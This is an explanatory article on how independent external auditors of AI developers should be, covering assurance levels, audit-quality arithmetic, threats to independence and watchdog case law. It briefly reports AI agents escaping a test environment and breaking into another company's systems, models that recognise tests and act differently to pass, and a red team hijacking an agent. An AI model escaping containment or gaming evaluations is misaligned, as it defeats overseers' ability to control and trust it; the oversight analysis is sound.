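# Independence and adversarial stance of external auditors of AI developers

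## Who audits AI developers, and for whom

An external auditor of an AI developer is an outside body that examines the company's AI systems, or how the company is run, and reports a judgement that others rely on. The idea comes from older industries, especially finance, where accountants check a company's books on behalf of shareholders and lenders. It is still new in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside testers early access to their models in informal pilots around 2023. Three years later, the leading American developers had voluntarily promised to let outsiders assess their safety practices. Writers on the subject disagree about whether an auditor should try to refute the developer's safety claims or help the developer improve its systems. They also disagree about how an auditor can remain independent of a company that decides what the auditor sees.

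### The developer, the auditor and the people who rely on the report

An audit needs three parties. The developer builds the AI system and holds nearly all the evidence about it, including the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves), the training records, the incident reports and the minutes of the meeting that approved the release. The auditor examines some of that evidence. The audit's users read the auditor's report because they cannot examine the evidence themselves. They include regulators, the public, businesses that buy access to the model, insurers and investors.

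Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, expects much of the demand for audits to come from their commercial readers. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes auditing but conducts no audits. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he says that large customers may insist on an audit before they build on a model, insurers may make one a condition of cover, and investors may want one before they invest a billion dollars. So far, though, the most visible pressure for audits has come from accidents and politics.

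Readers of audits do not all need the same assurance. A firm choosing a model for its help desk wants to know whether the safeguards work roughly as advertised, while a government that has agreed with a rival power to restrict certain kinds of training wants to know whether anyone is lying. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a single notion of an audit would serve such different readers badly.

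The readers all depend on somebody else's word. A developer's own safety report draws on inside knowledge, but it comes from the party with the most to lose from bad news. Outsiders who test only the public product have less to lose, but they see far less. An auditor is supposed to see the inside evidence without having a stake in the findings, but the developer supplies that evidence, and auditors who want to see more of it next year need the developer's goodwill.

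Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 safeguards have a serious fault, and that an auditor catches 16 of them, never raises a false alarm and reports everything it finds. It issues 84 clean reports, 4 of them for faulty safeguards, so a customer who reads a clean report faces a risk of just under 5 per cent that the safeguard is faulty. If the auditor keeps quiet about half the faults it catches because it hopes to be invited back, 12 of its 92 clean reports are for faulty safeguards, and the risk rises to 13 per cent. If it keeps quiet about all of them, the risk is 20 per cent, the same as with no audit.

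The customer reads the same clean report each time, so she cannot tell from it which kind of auditor wrote it, and if she could test the safeguard herself she would not need the report. She can, however, ask who pays the auditor, who can dismiss it, and who may edit its report before publication. This is why independence matters more in auditing than in consulting, where the client who pays for the advice also lives with the result. Competence still matters, because an entirely honest auditor that catches only one fault in five leaves the customer with a risk of nearly 17 per cent, which is higher than with the half-silent expert.

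### Kinds of scrutiny

People in the field use "auditor", "evaluator" and "assessor" loosely for outsiders who do very different work. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms that a particular claim is true (such as how much computing power a training run used), from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. They use "audit" for work that includes both and requires deep access to information that the company does not publish.

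Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as a management function that checks a company's governance, risk management and internal controls and reports directly to the board. By design, it has unrestricted access to internal information, which few outsiders get. A company may hire an outside firm to do the work, but the findings still go to the board, and regulators and customers learn what the board chooses to share.

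A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as write working code that exploits a security hole. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Related tests measure propensity, or what the model tends to do, such as lie to its users. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to know whether such results hold outside the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. A good score supports a narrow claim about one model under test conditions and is poor evidence of how the company behaves.

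Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. In July 2025 a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The team found two security holes and at first thought them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and the company had good reason to present the partnership as a success. Even so, it is a fair example of how a red team finds specific security holes and gives the developer a chance to close them.

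A full audit covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the models and the systems around them, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and governance, including who may approve a release and whether staff follow the written rules. They want to prevent what they call an abstraction error, where an auditor reaches a correct finding about one component and readers mistake it for a finding about the company. For example, the flagship product may be well controlled while engineers use a riskier internal model with broader permissions. Or the public interface may be secure while the weights sit on a poorly defended server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

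Developers classify outside work by what it does for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report on practice among the industry body's member companies, lists three uses: confirming the developer's own assessments, testing its claims by methods the assessor chooses, and supplying expertise or extra staff. The Forum describes the third use as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity at busy times. Such work may be excellent, but it is hard to see why anyone should call it an audit if nobody outside the company relies on the result.

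### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At level 1 (limited assurance), an auditor spends a few weeks or months on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. A level 2 (moderate) audit takes months or longer and adds internal documents and interviews across several departments. The auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Level 3 (high) is a multiyear engagement in which auditors may examine any system, process or decision. At level 4 (very high), several teams monitor the company continuously, inspect its facilities at short notice and check tamper-evident logs to catch deliberate deception, including even fairly small hidden training runs.

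According to the paper's summary, auditors at level 4 can rule out "materially significant deception", but the detailed description makes exceptions for wholly new evasion techniques and unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography. Level 4 is also still only a plan. Brundage and colleagues judged it infeasible at the start of 2026, and level 3 very difficult at the least. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for the most capable AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, though they concede that level 1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. For now, even the better audits on offer rely on the developer's good faith, and an auditor who suspects the company is lying lacks the tools to establish whether it is.

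### The main auditors

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide work in this field, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman gave NPR. Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies. Eight names recur below.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and has begun to examine how developers monitor their own AI agents.
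- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* paraphrases as models covertly working against their developers' intentions.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research organisation; its work at OpenAI concerns gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations, the tests of whether a model does as its makers intend.
- Goodfire is a company whose field is interpretability, which Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) explains as the attempt to understand how models work internally.
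- SecureBio, another nonprofit, evaluates what models can do in biology.
- Faculty is an AI business that belongs to Accenture, the consulting firm with which Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership in September 2026.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests models before their release.
- CAISI, its American counterpart, evaluates models' abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology and other matters of national security.

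According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by the two government institutes have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the institutes, too, test at developers' invitation. OpenAI, for example, describes its agreements with both as voluntary.

### From informal pilots to public pledges

The best-known early case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and never had the version that OpenAI released. Many people came to think of METR as an auditor, but METR denied this in a post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which called its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude "informal pilots". Nondisclosure agreements covered all of the work, METR had neither a right nor a duty to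 share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally expected the findings to influence a release. The pilots therefore lacked one of the three parties to an audit, the reader who relies on the findings.

In June 2023 Anthropic (2023) urged the US government to empower third-party auditors with technical skill and the means to protect a company's secrets, but testing over the next two years was mostly voluntary, some of it done by the British and American state institutes. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at level 1. Their December 2025 survey of the field found that most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public, assessments were one-off snapshots, and confidential contracts set the terms. Several of the co-authors work at METR,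 Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know these conditions at first hand, but their organisations would also gain from deeper access.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to test a new role, the embedded evaluator, who works within the company and can consult its internal code, documents and staff. The public learned of this pilot only on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

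On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess the alignment of models during training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei as advocating "nuts and bolts" checks on whether a company does what it claims. Such checks are much closer to a full audit than to a capability evaluation. India.com's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces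 a post from the same day in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. Neither announcement settled who would choose the evaluators or what they would be allowed to publish.

On 29 September President Trump unveiled a voluntary accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed, among other things, to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. That wording covers a wide range of work, and evaluators told NPR that their field has no standards for how they deal with the companies or what their reports must include.

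## What independence means

An auditor is independent in fact when its ties to people with a stake in the result do not alter its judgement or its report. It is independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no tie likely to alter them. The distinction comes from accountancy. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) cites the code of ethics for Japan's accountants, which requires both independence in appearance and what it calls "independence of mind".

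Someone who reads the White House accord, which promises an independent auditor, can check only whether the auditor appears independent. Even an auditor who softened a sentence in the hope of another contract may not know that she did so. Regulators and universities therefore look at visible ties. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule from the US securities regulator, judges accountants by the investments that they or their relatives hold in a client and by employment links between accountant and client. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) treats as a conflict any situation in which financial or personal considerations could compromise a researcher's judgement. Under that definition, a researcher who buys shares in a company she studies has a conflict from that day, even if her work is faultless. Saying that an auditor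 has a conflict therefore does not accuse her of misconduct.

An auditor's actual independence can differ from how independent they appear. For example, a former engineer who still owns shares in the developer but publishes a damning report on it is independent in fact, though few readers would have counted on it beforehand. An evaluator who has no declared interests but has privately decided to apply for a job at the developer looks independent and may not be. The evaluator is the greater danger to readers because nothing warns them, though a sound report is also wasted if nobody believes it.

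People have long disagreed about how much independence to require of auditors. The US Supreme Court, in a passage quoted in POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie*, held that an accountant must "maintain total independence from the client at all times". The Cohen Commission, an American accounting inquiry of 1978, thought complete independence was practically impossible because the client hires and pays the auditor. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) starts from that remark. Strict rules can also have drawbacks. *Auditor Independence* (2024), an article in the Southern California Law Review, notes that in 2020 the SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, called the American rules "far-reaching and restrictive" and warned of unintended harm, and that the agency relaxed them soon afterwards. In AI, Brundage and colleagues warn that so many experts own shares in the leading developers that banning all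 of them could leave too few people able to do the work. Independence is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, which depends on whom the auditor is supposed to be independent of.

### Independent of whom?

An internal audit team can be independent of the engineers whose work it checks, and Ema and colleagues require independence of both internal and external auditors. Brundage and colleagues do not think such a team is independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance, since it still belongs to the company. These positions are compatible because the first concerns independence from the engineers and the second concerns independence from the company.

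An external auditor must above all be independent of the developer it audits, which may pay the auditor and can refuse access or threaten to sue. It must also be independent of the developer's rivals, because an evaluator that depended on one company's money would have a reason to find fault with that company's competitors. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It refuses donations from employees of any frontier AI company, which guards against influence from rivals as well as from the audited company. Working with five developers makes an evaluator less dependent on each of them, but it could also give the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the whole industry.

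Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence. A government may want a good report on a model its own agencies use, or a bad one on a company it dislikes. METR's supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. The rest comes from donations, including grants from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and The Pew Charitable Trusts. Donors rarely need to give instructions to influence an evaluator, because someone who funds research out of fear of a catastrophe may lose interest if the evaluator keeps reporting that all is well. Ties to donors or to a developer's rivals can therefore make an auditor too harsh, which compromises its independence just as being too lenient does.

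Professional ties are the hardest for an auditor to cut. The field is so small that the staff of different auditors may have studied together, worked for the same companies and formed the same opinions about which dangers matter. An evaluator who doesn't need a developer's money may find it harder to risk losing the good opinion of friends who work there.

It also matters which part of the auditor has the tie to the client. Reynolds and Francis found that at each of the five largest American accounting firms, the biggest client made up less than 0.2 per cent of the total sales of the companies the firm audited. In the local office that signed the report, however, the average client made up about 8 per cent of the office's total. They found no sign that the offices went easier on their large clients. An AI evaluator might work with ten developers and still have a two-person team that spends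 its whole year on one of them.

### Competence, access, impartiality and accountability

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung et al., 2023) treats independence as one of six things that outside scrutiny needs, though people often use "independent" as general praise for an auditor. The six form the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. An auditor can have any one of these without the others. For example, an auditor with no ties to the developer may still be incurious, or may have only two weeks for work that needs six months.

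Competence is the easiest quality to distinguish from independence. Ema and colleagues want AI auditors to know audit theory, the client's industry, the relevant law and ethics, and the technical detail of AI systems. They doubt that any one person knows all of this, so they expect teams to do the work. The two requirements do conflict, however, because the people who know a developer's systems best have usually worked there. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do a narrow technical task within an audit that somebody else leads.

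Access is separate from independence, but the developer's power to withdraw access can affect an auditor's independence. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a developer refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion and report it, as financial auditors do. The developer would then gain less by refusing.

Impartiality means judging every company by the same standard. A campaigner who takes no money from anyone may still judge the evidence poorly if they have already decided that a developer is reckless. To be fair to the company, Brundage and colleagues would let it correct factual errors in a draft and respond to the preliminary conclusions. Its objections would go on the record, and the auditor would make the final decision.

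Auditors need to be accountable as well as independent, because an auditor who answers to nobody is free to be careless. Ema and colleagues give the case of an auditor who passes a self-driving car's AI as safe before it causes an accident. The law must then settle how much of the blame the auditor bears, and if the burden is too heavy, few people will agree to audit. Accountability is less likely to conflict with independence if the auditor answers to someone with no stake in the finding. A professional body can punish sloppy work whatever the auditor concluded, whereas a developer that can dismiss its auditor is unlikely to be so even-handed.

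### Finding a fault and reporting it

The most widely cited definition of audit quality puts competence and independence into one formula. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined quality as the "market-assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Montenegro and Bras (2018), in *A Review of the Concept and Measures of Audit Quality*, explain that discovery depends on the auditor's competence, while independence governs what the auditor does about a misstatement it has found. In symbols:

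audit quality = P(find) × P(report, once found)

In an AI audit, a breach is a serious fault in a safeguard or in the company's conduct. An auditor's chance of finding one depends on access and time as well as skill.

DeAngelo used the definition to argue that large accounting firms are more independent. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain her reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Firms competing for a new client accept a loss in the first year because they expect to earn the money back later, once they know the client's business and the work costs less. The winning firm loses those later earnings if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage over it. But a firm that covers up for one client may lose all the others if the truth comes out, so a firm with many clients has more to lose by keeping quiet. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had yet demonstrated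 a significant learning effect. They also found the argument vague on why a firm with more to lose should be better at discovering breaches. Part of the argument still applies to AI, because an evaluator that has spent months learning how a developer's internal systems work loses that investment if the developer ends its access, even if it never charged a fee.

The table applies the formula to three auditors, using illustrative figures. Each auditor examines a system with a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault, never raises a false alarm, and issues a clean report.

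| Auditor | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of reporting it once found | Chance of doing both | Chance of a fault despite the clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with little access | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | about 26% |
| Dependent insider | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.175 | about 26% |
| Insider free to publish | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | about 16% |

The last column can be calculated by imagining 1,000 such systems, of which 300 have the fault. The insider who is free to publish reports 168 of them. The other 132 receive clean reports, as do the 700 sound systems, so about 16 per cent of the systems with clean reports (132 of 832) have the fault. The same calculation gives about 26 per cent for both the outsider and the dependent insider, so a clean report from either does little to reassure a reader who already put the chance of a fault at 30 per cent.

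Because the formula multiplies the two qualities, neither can make up for a serious lack of the other. If the dependent insider found every fault but reported no more often than before, the risk would be 24 per cent. Freedom to report is also worth more to an auditor who sees more. Raising the chance of reporting by ten percentage points adds 7 points to the insider's overall score and only 2 to the outsider's. Developers that give auditors deeper access without loosening the limits on publication therefore omit the change that would make this access useful to people outside the company.

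The words "market-assessed" in DeAngelo's definition mean that the appearance of independence matters too. Simunic and Stein argue that an auditor's name leads readers to revise their estimate of the chance that the accounts contain a serious error. Readers can do this correctly only if they know how candid the auditor is. If they mistake the dependent insider for one who is free to publish, they will put the risk at 16 per cent when it is 26 per cent. If they make the opposite mistake about a candid insider, they will think a system riskier than it is and gain nothing from the auditor's candour.

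Among other simplifications, the model treats finding and reporting as separate, although an auditor who fears conflict with the developer may avoid looking for faults that would cause it. If ties also cut the dependent insider's chance of finding the fault from 0.70 to 0.40, its overall score falls to 0.10 and the remaining risk rises to nearly 28 per cent. A developer might also restrict what an outspoken auditor can see. If that cut the free insider's chance of finding the fault to 0.30, the risk would rise back to about 25 per cent.

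The assumption of no false alarms is also generous, particularly to an auditor whose donors or friends expect bad news. If the insider who is free to publish reported a fault in one out of ten sound systems, 29 per cent of its critical reports would be mistaken. A "breach" also presupposes a rule. Accountants have detailed rules, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough. A dependent auditor can therefore decide that a fault is not serious instead of suppressing the finding.

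Repairs are the most awkward omission. If the developer quietly fixed every fault that the dependent insider found, fewer than 10 per cent of the systems with clean reports would still have a fault, a lower rate than any in the table. But the reader has only the developer's word that it made the repairs.

### Five threats to independence

The international code of ethics for accountants describes in more detail how ties to a client compromise an auditor's independence. It names five threats, each with a clear counterpart in AI.

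- Self-interest: an evaluator tones down a finding because it wants early access to the developer's next model.
- Self-review: an evaluator helps to design a safeguard and later has to judge whether the safeguard works.
- Advocacy: an evaluator lobbies alongside a developer for a bill, and then assesses the company's safety claims.
- Familiarity: an embedded evaluator who has shared an office with the safety team for a year stops asking for proof of what they tell her.
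- Intimidation: a developer hints that it will end the arrangement, or go to court over a confidentiality clause, if a finding appears in print.

Self-interest and intimidation mostly affect what an auditor reports, whereas familiarity and self-review make her less likely to find faults. An embedded evaluator who trusts the people around her can miss faults in their work, and a person who designed a safeguard tends to overlook the weaknesses she missed when designing it. The usual reading of DeAngelo, which equates independence with the probability of reporting a fault once found, is therefore too simple, because some ties lower the probability of finding the fault as well.

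A threat to independence is a reason for precaution, but it does not show that an auditor has yielded to it. For example, METR developed a prototype for tying a developer's safeguards to the measured abilities of its models, and METR says many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. When METR examines how such a company manages risk, it may be assessing a policy based on its own proposal. This is a mild case of self-review, and METR has a policy of disclosing in its assessments any conflicts that it could not remove. *Bayesian and Belief-Functions Formulas for Auditor Independence Risk Assessment* (Srivastava, Mock and Turner, 2009) offers formulas that weigh threats against safeguards to estimate the risk that an auditor is not independent. Nobody has the data to apply these formulas to AI auditors, but they draw attention to how much of a threat remains once precautions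 are in place.

### Two hard cases

An auditor might take no money from the developer, own none of its shares, and expect nothing in return for a favorable report, yet still share the developer's outlook. Like the company's founders, she might believe that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does, that this company is the most careful of those building it, and that a harsh report would help its less careful rivals.

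Whether she is independent depends on why she holds these beliefs. If she reached them by herself and would lose nothing by changing her mind, she is independent in fact, because no tie is altering her judgement. But she is not impartial, since she would judge the same evidence more harshly if it came from a company she distrusted. If her friendships, invitations and next job all depend on her keeping the same opinions, she has a tie, and it may be stronger than a fee because no register of interests would record it. She probably could not tell which case applies to her. In either case, cutting financial ties would not help, but adding a second auditor with different convictions would, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors.

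METR meets the financial half of this description. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR exists to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, a premise that doesn't flatter them. But the access and tokens are very valuable to an organisation that studies frontier models, and a developer could withdraw both, so METR has something to lose even though developers don't pay for its assessments.

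The opposite case is an auditor whom the developer pays well, under a contract that guarantees publication of the full report. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated, so it would presumably not regard the fee in itself as disqualifying. The guarantee prevents the developer from suppressing what the auditor has written, but the auditor can still leave things out of the report or decide not to run certain tests. A fee that stays the same whatever the findings is not enough either. Brundage and colleagues point out that the auditor may still believe that future work, or continued access, depends on a favourable result.

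This auditor could well be independent in fact. To look independent too, it would need further protection against losing the next contract, such as a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short or renew. Guaranteed publication might be worth having even without that protection. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the wish for more work reduces the paid auditor's chance of finding a fault from 0.70 to 0.45, while guaranteed publication keeps its chance of reporting a fault it finds at 0.80. A clean report then leaves a risk of about 22 per cent that a fault exists. If an unpaid insider had the same reduced chance of finding the fault but no right to publish, and reported only a quarter of what it found, the risk would be over 27 per cent.

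## Adversarial, neutral and supportive auditors

An auditor with no ties to a developer still has to decide how to treat the developer's claims. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack. A supportive auditor looks for requests that the model wrongly answers so that the engineers can block them. A neutral auditor measures the refusal rate and reports it, whether or not it supports the claim. An adversarial auditor tries to refute the claim by searching for wording that gets a harmful answer.

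| | Adversarial | Neutral | Supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor presumes | The claim may well be false | Nothing either way | The developer is honest and wants to get it right |
| Whom she serves | People whom a false claim could hurt | Everyone who relies on the report | The developer |
| What counts as success | A refutation, or a serious attempt that fails | An accurate answer | A safer system |
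| What she does with a finding | Takes it to people who can act on it, whether or not the developer likes it | Reports it, good or bad, against a stated criterion | Gives it to the engineers and helps them fix the fault |

These approaches can lead to different findings about the same model. Suppose the model refuses every harmful request except those written as a scene from a play, and only one in a thousand takes that form. A neutral auditor who tries 300 typical harmful requests has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failure. An adversarial auditor who knows the usual tricks may find this failure in an afternoon, but finding it doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. The developer's claim that the model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests would be true, but anyone who learned the trick could get past the safeguard every time.

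### Stance and independence

An auditor's stance does not depend on whether she is independent. A security firm that a developer hires to break into its systems is adversarial in its methods but not independent, because the developer pays it, owns the report and decides whether to hire it again. A retired professor who takes no fee and sends the safety team her suggestions is independent but supportive, because she wants to improve the system.

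Employees can be adversarial too. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) recall that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models. The researchers were willing to challenge the company's technology, but the company controlled their jobs and what they could publish.

The usual names for audits describe the auditor's relationship to the company, not whether the auditor is adversarial, neutral or supportive. In the convention Raji and colleagues set out, a company carries out first-party audits of its own products, a contractual partner carries out second-party audits, and an ostensibly independent body carries out third-party audits. They add that people may call a hired consultant a third party, even though the consultant's work doesn't count as external oversight because the company pays for it. The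 convention also doesn't apply the word "audit" to investigations by journalists, academics and campaigners, even though Raji and colleagues credit such outsiders with some of the most striking discoveries of harm by algorithms.

### The watchdog and the bloodhound

Accountants have argued since the 1890s about what an auditor should presume. The Kingston Cotton Mill Company, an English firm, reported profits and paid dividends for years before it collapsed in 1894, although it had been losing money for at least four years. *The Duties of Auditors*, a July 1896 article in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald, explains that the manager deceived the auditors by overstating the quantity and value of the cotton and yarn in the mill. They copied his figures into the balance sheet with the note "as per manager's certificate". The company's other books recorded how much cotton it had bought and how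 much yarn it had sold. If the auditors had compared those books with the manager's figures, they would have seen that the mill could not have had as much stock as he claimed.

The trial judge held that the auditors should have suspected something and ordered them to repay the dividends, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision. Lord Justice Lindley objected to the idea that an auditor is "bound to be suspicious", as distinct from reasonably careful. Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor a watchdog but not a bloodhound. He thought an auditor could assume that trusted employees were honest, but had to fully investigate anything suspicious. *Exploring the pedigree of the watchdog metaphor* (Chandler, 1998) argues that Lopes developed the image from a phrase already in common use.

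Chandler (1996), in *Lessons of auditors' responsibilities*, points out that the same court had recently held the auditors liable in another case of improperly paid dividends, so the judges were not excusing auditors in general. Still, one London newspaper complained that the Kingston judgment turned auditors into counting machines. The rule is partly circular, because the auditors had no duty to compare the books unless something made them suspicious, and the comparison was what would have made them suspicious.

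The same difficulty arose in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Guardian Insurance Company of Canada v. Sharp* (1940), which concerned a cashier at an advertising company. He kept cash that customers had paid and replaced it in the bank deposits with cheques from other customers, whose debts the company had given up on. He left those cheques out of the books, so the totals still matched. The auditors checked the totals and suggested writing to every customer to confirm what each one owed. The vice-president refused, saying the company's internal controls were good enough, and the auditors accepted his answer. The scheme ran for more than four years, until someone noticed a missing credit of $13.50.

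The auditors then made a special investigation and traced the whole loss of $6,756.41. The court nevertheless found that they had not been negligent in the earlier audits. Justice Taschereau wrote that auditors are not detectives, whereas special investigators must often presume theft because somebody already suspects it. The same firm had examined the company's books in both roles, and it found the fraud only as an investigator, when it already knew that money was missing. An AI evaluator is in much the same position as those auditors when a developer turns down a test on the grounds that its own monitoring is good enough.

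The U.S. Supreme Court used the word "watchdog" in a different sense in a 1984 case about the accounting firm Arthur Young. The tax authorities wanted the papers in which the firm had analysed weak points in the tax position of its client, Amerada Hess. Amerada told the firm not to hand them over, and an appeal court protected the papers, comparing them to a lawyer's private notes. The justices unanimously rejected the comparison, reasoning that a lawyer must present the client's case in the best light, while an auditor is a "public watchdog" who owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, shareholders and the investing public.

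Lopes was describing what an auditor should presume, and the American court was describing whom she should serve. An auditor can be a watchdog in one sense without being one in the other, since she might serve the public faithfully and still believe everything the manager tells her. But the American court said that an auditor cannot be content with the company's assurances and must check the facts for herself as far as possible. If she became convinced that the managers were holding back relevant information, she could not give the accounts a clean opinion.

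### Professional scepticism

Accountants now call the attitude they want from auditors "professional scepticism". The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing standards, requires auditors to plan and carry out their work knowing that the accounts may be seriously wrong. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in Fraud Going Concern Standards* (2025) adds that there is no single way to demonstrate this attitude. Researchers disagree about how much distrust it should involve. Under neutrality, the auditor neither believes nor disbelieves the managers, while under presumptive doubt she assumes some dishonesty until the evidence indicates otherwise.

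The choice of stance affects how much evidence an auditor needs. Suppose a check is three times as likely to come out clean if the managers' statement is true as if it is false, and the auditor accepts the statement once the chance that it is false drops below 5 per cent. An auditor who trusts the managers and starts by putting that chance at 2 per cent needs no checks. A neutral auditor who starts at 50 per cent needs three independent checks, all clean, and an auditor who presumes doubt and starts at 70 per cent needs four. On these invented figures, moving from trust to neutrality adds far more work than moving from neutrality to doubt. The calculation only works for checks that a false statement is more likely to fail, which excludes the mill manager's certificate because a dishonest manager will sign as readily as an honest one.

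Quadackers, Groot and Wright (2014), in *Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, compared neutrality and presumptive doubt in an experiment with 96 auditors, from seniors to partners, at one of the four largest accounting firms in the Netherlands. They measured neutrality with a questionnaire on professional scepticism, and presumptive doubt with a questionnaire on trust in other people, scored in reverse. Presumptive doubt predicted sceptical judgements and decisions better than neutrality did, especially where the client's controls were riskier. They took this as support for presumptive doubt, since auditing standards call for more scepticism where the risk is higher. But the experiment measured how sceptical the auditors were, and a very sceptical auditor can still be wrong, so the result doesn't show that distrustful auditors catch more fraud.

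The official rules favour neutrality in gathering evidence. IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) says that auditors must design procedures that are not biased towards either corroborating or contradicting what managers assert. The revised standard applies to accounts for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The latest British version, the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 240* (2021), which the council revised again in March 2026, applies to the same periods. Sir Donald Brydon had wanted to go further in his review of British auditing. According to IAS Plus' *Sir Donald Brydon issues his report* (2019), he recommended adding "professional suspicion" to scepticism, an idea Lindley had protested against in 1896.

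By the IAASB's test, a red team that looks only for ways to break a safeguard is biased towards contradicting the developer, while a demonstration that the developer has scripted is biased towards supporting the developer. An auditor could use both and remain neutral, as long as she also ran tests that could have favoured either side and explained how much weight each kind of evidence deserved.

### Three audits of algorithms

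Researchers had audited commercial algorithms in several of these ways before anyone proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. The best-known adversarial example is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They worked without the companies' consent and used only the products on sale. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so the researchers assembled pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and compared the error rates by gender and skin type. The highest error rate for any of the systems was 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women.

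In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through new versions of the three systems and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies that *Gender Shades* had named. It was 31.4 per cent for Amazon's product and 22.5 per cent for Kairos's.

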